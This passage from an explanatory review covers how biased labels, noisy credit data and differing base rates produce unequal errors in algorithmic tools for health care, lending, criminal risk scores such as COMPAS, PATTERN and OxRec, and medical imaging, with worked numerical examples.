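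*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the algorithm's developer and the hospital should have done a "proxy audit" before using the algorithm. The audit would have meant asking what health costs measure, and for whom, and checking the algorithm's scores against clinical data linked to the insurance claims. The hospital already had the data that Obermeyer and colleagues later used to check the scores.

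### Arrest as a measure of offending

Courts use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the training data usually record only whether the police arrested the person again. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, because nobody reports them or the police can't identify the offender. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) notes ample evidence that racial minorities in the US face a higher risk of arrest, especially for offences that the police actively look for, such as drug and traffic offences. Yet much of the research on unequal error rates in reoffending scores treats rearrest as equivalent to reoffending.

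Some researchers reply that arrests for violent crimes are much less distorted. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial make-up of the people arrested roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues tested this claim with police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

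| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For violent crimes, white offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders. Much of the gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville and its surroundings, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police forces may put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, and that communities with a history of heavy policing may be less willing to cooperate. Differences in how police forces record crimes could also contribute.

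The reply therefore holds up fairly well for murder and rape, at least with regard to race. It is much weaker for robbery and assault, which make up about 97% of the incidents. A model trained on these arrests would tend to understate the risk of reoffending in places with low arrest rates, where a larger share of offenders are Black. Drug arrests are likely to distort scores in the opposite direction. If a tool is trained on arrests of every kind, the arrest data alone can't show which effect is larger.

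Even a racially balanced label can be wrong in other ways. Someone with a 40% chance of committing one simple assault next year has about a 10% chance of being arrested for it in Memphis and 22% in Nashville. Because only about a quarter of recorded rapes lead to an arrest, a tool trained on arrests may rate people likely to commit rape as less dangerous than people equally likely to commit an aggravated assault.

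These figures cover only crimes known to the police. According to a national survey of victims that Fogliato and colleagues cite, only about two in five violent victimisations were reported in 2019. The police data also count most Hispanic people as white. The results may not apply to other states or to crimes with several offenders.

### Why more information can make predictions worse

Developers often give a model every piece of information that improves its predictions. When the label is distorted, this can make the model worse at predicting the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

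Suppose two people each had two arrests last year. The first lives in a heavily policed area, where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the second lives where only a fifth do. Their arrests then suggest about four offences by the first person and ten by the second. Suppose also that comparable people in both areas commit six offences a year on average, and that each person's offending next year falls halfway between last year's level and this average. The first person will commit five offences, leading to 2.5 arrests on average, and the second will commit eight, leading to 1.6. A model that uses only their past arrests gives both people the same score. If it also uses where they live, it gives the first person a higher score, which correctly predicts more arrests even though the second person will commit more offences.

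The general result compares a model with and without the extra feature, assuming that each makes the best possible prediction of the label from its inputs. In simplified notation, it is:

change in squared error on the true outcome = V − 2C

V is the average variance of the larger model's predictions among people whom the smaller model can't tell apart. C is the average covariance, among the same people, between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome. C is positive if people with higher predictions tend to have higher true outcomes.

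If the label is correct, or differs from the truth only by independent random noise, C equals V and the extra feature reduces the error by V. But if C is zero or negative, any feature that changes the predictions increases the error. In the example, if the people with two arrests are split evenly between the two areas, V is about 0.2 and C is about −0.7, so the squared error rises by about 1.6.

For a single feature with a linear effect on the prediction, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule. The developer should leave the feature out if, among otherwise similar people, it is related to the label and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the true outcome. The developer can see from the data how the feature relates to the label, but usually has to assume how it relates to the true outcome. The rule misses some harmful features, because V − 2C is still above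 zero when C is positive but less than half of V.

The researchers applied this to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. A simple model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and a more complex model also used whether the latest arrest was in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody knew who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending with a formula. The formula gives a 30-year-old with two past arrests a 43% chance of reoffending if the latest arrest was outside the heavily policed districts. An adjustable number, ρ, raises or lowers the chance for arrests inside those districts. With ρ at −0.5, the same person would have a 31% chance if arrested there.

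The simple model was better at telling simulated reoffenders from others when ρ was negative, and the complex model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice of model therefore depends on ρ, but the simulation provides no evidence about how neighbourhood and offending are actually related in that county.

The health-cost data allow a more direct test because they include a measure of illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the data, which protects patients' privacy, to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including demographic details and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients, even though it was also trained to predict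 cost.

### Finding an independent measure

In medicine, an auditor can often get better labels for a small sample. In the example with equal true need, careful examinations of 200 randomly chosen people from each group would find about 60 in need in each, while their records would list about 54 in group A and 36 in group B. Better labels can also improve the model. Petersen and colleagues cite Daneshjou and colleagues, who greatly reduced differences in how well skin-disease models performed across skin colours by training the models further on cases confirmed by biopsy.

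Independent measures of offending are harder to find, but some exist. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. Another study, in Seattle, used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs, and found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered them.

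Researchers can use surveys of crime victims to check whether arrests reflect the racial make-up of offenders overall, but not whether a particular defendant reoffended. They can also ask people about their own offending, but Fogliato and colleagues note that these data come mainly from young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County in Arizona, and may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.

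## Less reliable information about some borrowers: credit scores

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower has repaid, which records the outcome more directly than a medical bill or an arrest does. But it has to decide whether to lend before then, and it knows much less about some applicants than about others. Its estimates therefore have larger random errors for the applicants it knows less about, who in the US more often have low incomes or belong to a racial or ethnic minority.

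### From credit file to score

Credit bureaus collect reports from lenders and other companies about what people owe and whether they pay on time. A scoring formula turns each person's file into a number. VantageScore 4.0, a common US score, runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. Such scores depend on repayment history, balances, and the number and age of accounts (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, *Credit Access in the United States*, 2026). The exact formula is secret, but it is not allowed to use race, income, address or age.

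A credit file with twelve accounts over fifteen years shows how a person has coped with good times and bad. A thin file, such as one with a single credit card opened last year, contains so little information that one forgotten phone bill can dominate it. Two equally reliable people with thin files can therefore get very different scores if only one of them happens to miss a bill.

Some people have no score. In December 2020, 2.7% of US adults had no credit record, according to Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, a report from the US consumer finance regulator. Another 9.8% had a record that a widely available model could not score because it showed no recent activity or contained too little information. The two groups totaled about 32 million people.

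### How noise leads to refusals

Suppose we could express people's true creditworthiness in points, like a credit score. Among a lender's applicants, it averages 640, with a standard deviation of 50, and the lender approves anyone whose creditworthiness it estimates at 660 or more. Scores are right on average, but each contains a random error, with a standard deviation of 25 points for thick files and 50 for thin ones.

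A careful lender won't take a high score at face value, because a high score is more likely to contain a lucky error than an unlucky one. The best estimate lies somewhere between the score and the average for similar applicants:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average

The weight w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. For thick files it is 2,500 / (2,500 + 625) = 0.8, and for thin files it is 2,500 / (2,500 + 2,500) = 0.5.

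| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for an applicant whose true level is 700 | 688 | 670 |
| Chance that the lender refuses this applicant | 8% | 34% |
| Average estimate for an applicant whose true level is 620 | 624 | 630 |
| Chance that the lender approves this applicant | 4% | 12% |

The lender's estimates are right on average for both kinds of file, so applicants it estimates at 670 have an average true creditworthiness of 670. Yet it refuses the reliable applicant four times as often if the file is thin. Noise helps some unreliable applicants with thin files, because their estimates move up toward the average.

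Overall, the lender approves 33% of applicants with thick files and 29% of those with thin files. If it set its threshold below the average, at 620, noise would raise the approval rate instead. The harm is greatest for reliable people in a group with a low average score. If applicants with thin files averaged 600 rather than 640, the lender would refuse the applicant at 700 about two-thirds of the time.

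Chance determines which reliable applicants lose out, but the error carries over from one application to the next. A second lender that checks the same file the next day will see it too.

### Measuring the noise

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much noisier credit scores are for some Americans than for others. They linked credit reports on 50 million anonymous consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, with property deeds, information about mortgage lenders and a marketing database. They inferred from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and classified the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

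Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the two years after applying. This is an imperfect substitute, because among people who got a mortgage, only 35% of those who fell behind on it had also fallen this far behind on another debt.

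The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking everyone who repays above everyone who defaults gives 1. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0 was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones.

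To test whether the scoring formula was at fault, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. The table gives the AUC on a separate test sample. The models in the last three rows use a machine-learning method called XGBoost.

| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore only | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
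| One new model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, with both groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

A separate model for minority applicants made almost no difference, which suggests that the shared formula did not suit them badly. The information in applicants' credit files mattered much more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people with a serious past default, who were about twice as common among minority applicants.

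Differences in default history, file thickness and account types explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, and adding payday loan records didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict. If so, some of the noise would remain even with a complete file.

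### The effect on mortgage approvals

A lower AUC doesn't prove that a score is noisier, because people with similar true risks are also harder to rank. Blattner and Nelson separated the two effects with a model of a mortgage lender. The lender sees a credit score and other information, such as the loan's size relative to the home's value. It combines them with the group average, as in the formula above, and approves applicants whose result is above a threshold.

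To estimate how much lenders know about applicants, the researchers needed the default rate of borrowers who only just get approved. US regulators regularly examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more readily shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans in that period and has three extra defaults, its borderline borrowers default 30% of the time. If lenders knew nothing, borderline borrowers would be no riskier than average ones, so a larger gap between their default rates means lenders have better information.

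The actual default rate was 6.9% for borderline minority borrowers and 6.3% for borderline non-minority borrowers. These rates are close, so they are not evidence that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. But the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

In the model, lenders approve 54.5% of non-minority applicants and 37.4% of minority applicants. When Blattner and Nelson reduced the noise for minority applicants to the non-minority level, approvals of minority applicants rose to 45.4%. This narrowed the gap by a little under half, from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. The rate of wrongful refusals fell from 9.7% to 6.0%, and the rate of wrongful approvals fell from 14.1% to 5.1%.

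In the paper's estimates, equal precision raised the approval rate for low-income applicants only from 35.7% to 36.5%, compared with 53.5% for higher-income applicants. Low-income applicants' scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy to begin with. The abstract's claim that equal precision could roughly halve the disparities for "disadvantaged groups" therefore doesn't hold for these approvals. The estimates are also based on refinancing loans in lower-income areas, and on the assumption that lenders weigh their information as well as possible.

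### From refusal back to a thin file

A refused applicant loses the chance to build the record that would have justified approval. Two years after applying, 94% of accepted applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data had a mortgage on their file, compared with 45% of refused applicants. Scores are more accurate for people with a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson call this lasting effect of a refusal "credit score hysteresis". A chance error in one year can therefore leave a person with a thinner file and a noisier score years later.

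Lenders also learn more from wrongly approving applicants than from wrongly refusing them. A default enters the lender's data, but the lender never finds out that an applicant it refused would have repaid.

It is less clear how much of the racial gap in scores begins with a lack of access to credit. Bakker and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 94% of Black Americans had a credit file, compared with 91% of all Americans. Black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average, and white 30-year-olds had 11. The age and type of a person's first account explained almost none of the gap in scores between Black and white people.

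Late payments explained far more. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had fallen at least 90 days behind on an account in the previous four years, most often on a phone or utility bill. This evidence weakens the idea that young Black adults have low scores mainly because lenders denied them credit at the start. It is consistent with the finding about noise, since predictions based on a file with past defaults are also less accurate than those based on a clean one.

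### Scores that are wrong on average

A score can also be too high or too low for a whole group. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years. The score therefore understated the risk for Black borrowers. An earlier study by the company behind VantageScore found no such gap, but it inferred race from postcodes, and Bakker and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to this method.

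Noise alone can produce a gap like this. In the earlier example, a score of 700 on a thin file implies a true level of 670 if the group average is 640, but only 650 if the average is 600. People in the lower-scoring group will default more often at the same score, even though the errors in their scores average zero. Blattner and Nelson found the same effect in simulations. Distinguishing noise from consistent error requires further evidence, such as how well the score ranks people within each group.

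In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 through a US online platform that approves and prices loans automatically. They reasoned that if the platform priced risk accurately, it should earn similar returns from every group. It earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men.

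The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs. Their model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. The actual interest rates showed the same pattern. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men, so women on average paid too much for their true risk.

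Adding race and gender to the model corrected these averages but barely improved its predictions of which individual borrowers would repay (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667). Coots and colleagues estimate that using the new model would raise approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black borrowers. They note that US law before the 2026 rule changes prohibited lenders from using such a model.

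Changing the model is the right remedy when scores are off by a similar amount for everyone in a group, but it works badly against noise. In the earlier example, adding 20 points to every estimate for a thin file would cut the refusal rate for the applicant at 700 from 34% to 12%, but would raise the approval rate for the applicant at 620 from 12% to 34%. If the lender instead obtained rent or bank records that gave a second, independent reading as precise as a thick credit file, it would refuse the applicant at 700 only 5% of the time and approve the applicant at 620 only 2% of the time.

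### New data and better models

Tests with real borrowers suggest more modest gains. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem Factsheet* (2025) summarises a study by FinRegLab, a US non-profit organisation, of cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account. The researchers compared their models' predictions with what happened on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019 (SME Finance Forum, *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, 2026). Adding cash-flow data improved accuracy and access to credit, but switching to machine learning improved them more, and doing both worked best. However, the data were too limited to show clearly what happened to people with little or no credit history, who have the most to gain.

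Cash-flow data may also help younger business owners, because lenders to small firms often look at the owner's personal credit score. Up to age 40, each extra year of an owner's age raises the chance of approval by 0.29 percentage points, according to NBER's *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit* (2025). In a study of over 38,000 loans from two online lenders, FinRegLab (2025) found that cash-flow data helped most with new firms and owners short of money.

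Machine learning seems to help borrowers with poor data even without new data sources. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with their own model and found theirs more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better. Blattner and Nelson's results show a similar improvement, although their conclusion that the data, not the algorithm, are the problem appears to conflict with this finding. Their new model was more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for non-minority applicants, but it improved predictions for both groups and left most of the gap between them.

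More information about people with little credit history helps those who are reliable borrowers, but it also reveals risks that their credit files didn't show, so it doesn't raise everyone's score. Bakker and colleagues cite work by Fuster and colleagues suggesting that adding more account information would widen the gap in scores between Black and white mortgage applicants.

New data can also bring new errors. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), based on fieldwork in Kenya, describes start-ups that extract financial information from customers' text messages because a dominant phone company controls the better data. Their staff interpret the messages using their own knowledge of local borrowing habits, which, according to the study, leaves room for misreading and bias.

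### Language models as loan officers

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests language-model lending decisions using 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair are identical except that one applicant has a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. This isolates the effect of the name, but it can't show whether the model predicts default less accurately for one group, because invented applicants don't repay or default.

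In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) started from real applications that US lenders had denied in 2023. They made 8,373 pairs by changing only the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its income relative to the surrounding area, which they kept similar. They then asked four small, openly available language models to approve or deny each version.

Three of the four models denied applications clearly more often when the applicants appeared to be buying in minority neighbourhoods. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one version of Meta's Llama denied 54.7% of the applications, compared with 34.0% for the same applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods. The applicants' finances were identical and the researchers set the models to give the same answer every time, so the error is systematic rather than noise from thin files.

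The fourth model, Mistral, showed almost no gap in decisions, but its reasons for denial differed between the original and altered versions of an application. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave the reason as "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. That reason is too vague to help an applicant much in fixing the problem.

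Telling the models to be fair had mixed results. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The applications didn't include credit scores or savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood than they would in practice. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use, or include human reviewers, who might catch such errors.

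## Unequal error rates when base rates differ: reoffending scores

In lending, thin credit files make the estimates noisier, which leads to more wrongful refusals. But error rates can also differ between two groups even when a score is equally trustworthy for both, because the outcome is more common in one group. Researchers worked out why during a dispute over a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending.

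### How courts use a risk score

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail fill in a questionnaire, and a program called COMPAS converts their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Elsewhere, such scores also inform parole and sentencing. Pennsylvania and Virginia allow them at sentencing if the sentence stays within the usual guidelines (Chouldechova, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, 2017).

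The score is normally advice, and a judge or parole board makes the decision. A high score also does not always lead to a harsher penalty. US federal courts use a different tool to plan supervision after conviction, and a high score on that tool can bring extra help.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues which argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and searched court and jail records for new arrests. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting a medium or high score as a flag. "Reoffended" here means arrested for a new crime within two years, and arrests are an imperfect record of offending.

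| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants.

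Northpointe based its reply on the last row of the table, which shows that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate, so a judge could read a flag the same way for either. Other researchers confirmed that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the defendants "wrongly classified as future criminals".

The figures have since held up fairly well. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the first and last rows of the table but barely changes the false positive and miss rates. Some critics thought ProPublica should have used a higher threshold, but Chouldechova found large gaps with a higher threshold too.

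### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sets of findings are connected. The share of flagged people who do reoffend is called the precision of the flag, or its positive predictive value (PPV). Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its miss rate. The people whom the tool correctly flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV people whom it wrongly flags. Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of those who don't reoffend:

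FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since its precision is 0.6, it flags 500 people in all, including 200 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group the base rate is 30%. The tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, so its false positive rate is about 17%.

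If two groups have equal precision but different base rates, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same miss rate. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from Black defendants' lower miss rate, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision of their flags.

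A developer could equalise the false positive rates while keeping precision equal, but only by missing more Black reoffenders. Chouldechova calculates that the miss rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70%. The developer could instead let precision differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

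- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. They can come close to holding only if the base rates are nearly equal or the score predicts almost perfectly.

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If reoffenders average y and everyone else averages x, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p). For example, if reoffenders average 60% in both groups, everyone else must average 40% in a group with a 50% base rate, but only about 17% in a group with a 30% base rate. When y is the same in both groups, x can also be the same only if y is 100%, which makes x zero.

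When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but a carelessly developed one can still fail all of them.

### A gap without a fault in the score

Suppose a perfectly calibrated score divides people into two types. The court flags everyone of the first type, 60% of whom will reoffend, and no one of the second type, 20% of whom will reoffend. Groups A and B differ only in how many people of each type they contain.

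| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (flagged) | 750 | 250 |
| People with a 20% risk (not flagged) | 250 | 750 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Miss rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Two people with the same risk get the same result regardless of group, yet group A's false positive rate is four times group B's. Under Chen and colleagues' method, all the error here counts as noise, so only new information about the people could reduce it.

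The gap is therefore linked to group and will recur with the next 2,000 people, even though the scores for group A aren't too high. An individual's flag isn't random either, because the same answers always give the same score. But nobody can tell in advance which of the flagged people won't reoffend.

The factors that Chouldechova could measure explain only part of the real COMPAS gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After accounting for age, sex, charge and number of past offences, they were still 1.72 times as high. The rest of the gap may come from other questionnaire answers, which could carry real information about risk or act as stand-ins for race.

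### What each side asks of a fair score

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a given score should be equally strong evidence whoever receives it. Otherwise, a judge has a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their race. Equalising error rates can also mean treating people with the same risk differently. To lower group A's false positive rate to 14% in the example, the court would have to leave unflagged about three-quarters of the people in group A with a 60% risk, while still flagging everyone in group B with that risk. Group A's miss rate would rise from 10% to 79%.

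But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A score that gave everyone their group's reoffending rate, 50% in group A and 30% in group B, would be calibrated even though it would be based only on group membership. A score can also be calibrated for one pair of groups but not another, as Lily Hu argues in a paper that the encyclopedia discusses. ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

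The other side of the debate starts from the harm to defendants, which is the same even if different base rates explain the whole gap in error rates. If a flag adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence, the average difference in extra time served between two groups' non-reoffenders is that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a flag that adds 12 months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months more on average.

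Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to misses as a warning sign. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every miss among Black defendants and about 0.8 among white defendants. Base rates also affect this ratio, so a difference is a reason to investigate but isn't enough to establish whether the score is unfair.

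The two positions conflict over where to set thresholds, but much less over other remedies. Better information reduces both kinds of error. A lighter consequence reduces the harm without changing the score. If a flag added 6 months instead of 12, the gap in time served would halve. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would be just if it had shown no racial gap. Detaining people for crimes they haven't yet committed is open to objection even when error rates are equal across groups. Narayanan treats error rates as a diagnostic that may reveal a discriminatory system, not as a target for developers to meet.

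### Recent evaluations

The US Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN to assess federal prisoners. Prisoners rated as lower-risk can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, while others can earn 10. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and followed them for three years. PATTERN has separate scales for any reoffending and for violent reoffending. The last column compares Black people's reoffending with that of white people with the same score.

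| Scale | Group | Base rate | Precision | False positive rate | Miss rate | Reoffending at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, men | White | 43% | 72% | 19% | 37% | |
| Any, men | Black | 50% | 66% | 41% | 23% | 6.6 points lower |
| Violent, men | White | 13% | 27% | 29% | 28% | |
| Violent, men | Black | 25% | 36% | 47% | 19% | 4.9 points higher |
| Any, women | White | 34% | 63% | 11% | 64% | |
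| Any, women | Black | 27% | 54% | 13% | 57% | 7.9 points lower |

Base rates explain only part of the first gap. If PATTERN had the same precision and miss rate for Black men as for white men, Chouldechova's identity would give a false positive rate of about 25% for Black men, not 41%. The last column suggests that the score also overstates Black men's risk of reoffending relative to white men's. The violence scale understates Black men's relative risk, yet they still have the higher false positive rate. An auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that both scales overstate Black men's relative risk.

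The figures for women are the clearest sign of a fault. Black women reoffended less often than white women, so their false positive rate would have been about 8% if precision and miss rates had been equal for both groups. It was actually 13%, slightly above the rate for white women.

The overstatement for Black men had grown since earlier reviews. The Bureau is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on reconviction data, which might replace rearrests as the outcome and reduce some of the difference. By contrast, Native American men were 12.5 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and 53% of the Native American men whom the general scale rated as lower-risk reoffended.

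The Dutch justice inspectorate found software faults in OxRec, a tool the probation service used to advise courts (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, "Risky use of algorithms", 2026). Since 2018, the software had applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also gave too little weight to drug problems and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.

The inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty and corrected versions. For general reoffending, the faulty version gave a risk category that was too low for 14.4% of combinations and too high for 6.7%. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of real defendants affected may differ. These errors are systematic, and correcting the program removes them, but it would not remove a gap that comes from base rates. The service paused the tool in February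 2026 to repair it.

The inspectorate also warned that two of OxRec's inputs, income and neighbourhood, could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background. The probation service had received a similar warning in 2020 but decided there was no discrimination without measuring whether there was any. In Britain, according to Narayanan, police changed their Harm Assessment Risk Tool because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

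### Comparison with judges

Without a risk score, a judge has to estimate the risk. Chouldechova cites a large literature in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals do. However, the two works cited for this point compare statistics with clinical judgement, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. A direct comparison is difficult because judges rarely write down a probability, and nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

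Replacing the score with a judge doesn't avoid the conflict between fairness measures. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human decision-makers. A judge whose private estimates were perfectly calibrated for both groups would produce the same kind of gap in error rates, though it would be harder to detect.

Inconsistency can make a judge look fairer. Suppose a judge in the two-type example mistakes one type for the other in a random 20% of cases. The false positive rate falls slightly in group A, from 60% to 56%, and roughly doubles in group B, from 14% to 29%. The gap is much narrower, but total errors rise from 350 to 410 in group A and from 250 to 350 in group B. If the judge were also biased, that would add a further gap, in whichever direction the bias runs.

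In practice, the choice is often between a judge alone and a judge or adviser who has seen a score. The Dutch probation service adopted its tools partly to counter unconscious bias among its staff. Staff could depart from OxRec's result if they gave reasons, but they heard in an internal podcast that their own judgement without OxRec was no better than a coin toss. OxRec had an AUC of 0.68 in a Dutch validation study (a coin toss would score 0.5). The inspectorate found that staff knew too little about how OxRec worked to tell when its result was less reliable.

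## Missed more often in images: patients and pedestrians

A reoffending score can have unequal error rates because the outcome is more common in one group. Models that read images have a further problem because some people are harder to pick out in a picture. Such a model receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each dot, or pixel, and calculates how likely the picture is to show something, such as a tumour or a pedestrian. It may miss one group more often because its training pictures included few people from that group, because pictures of the group contain less information, or because it learned to use group membership as a shortcut.

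### Few examples, poor visibility and shortcuts

Petersen and colleagues describe experiments by Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained models to recognise diseases on chest X-rays using different proportions of women and men. The models did better for each sex when more of the training patients were of that sex. But even a model trained only on women did worse for women than for men on some diseases, such as a collapsed lung. This may be because breast tissue partly hides the lungs in a frontal X-ray. If so, the extra error counts as noise in Chen and colleagues' method, and more X-rays of the same kind won't remove it.

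Raising one group's share of the training data can improve results for other groups too. In a study of Alzheimer's disease, Petersen and colleagues raised the share of women among the brain scans used for training while keeping the total number of scans fixed. Results improved slightly for both women and men. This can happen if the disease looks similar in both groups but one group's scans are clearer, so the model learns more from each scan.

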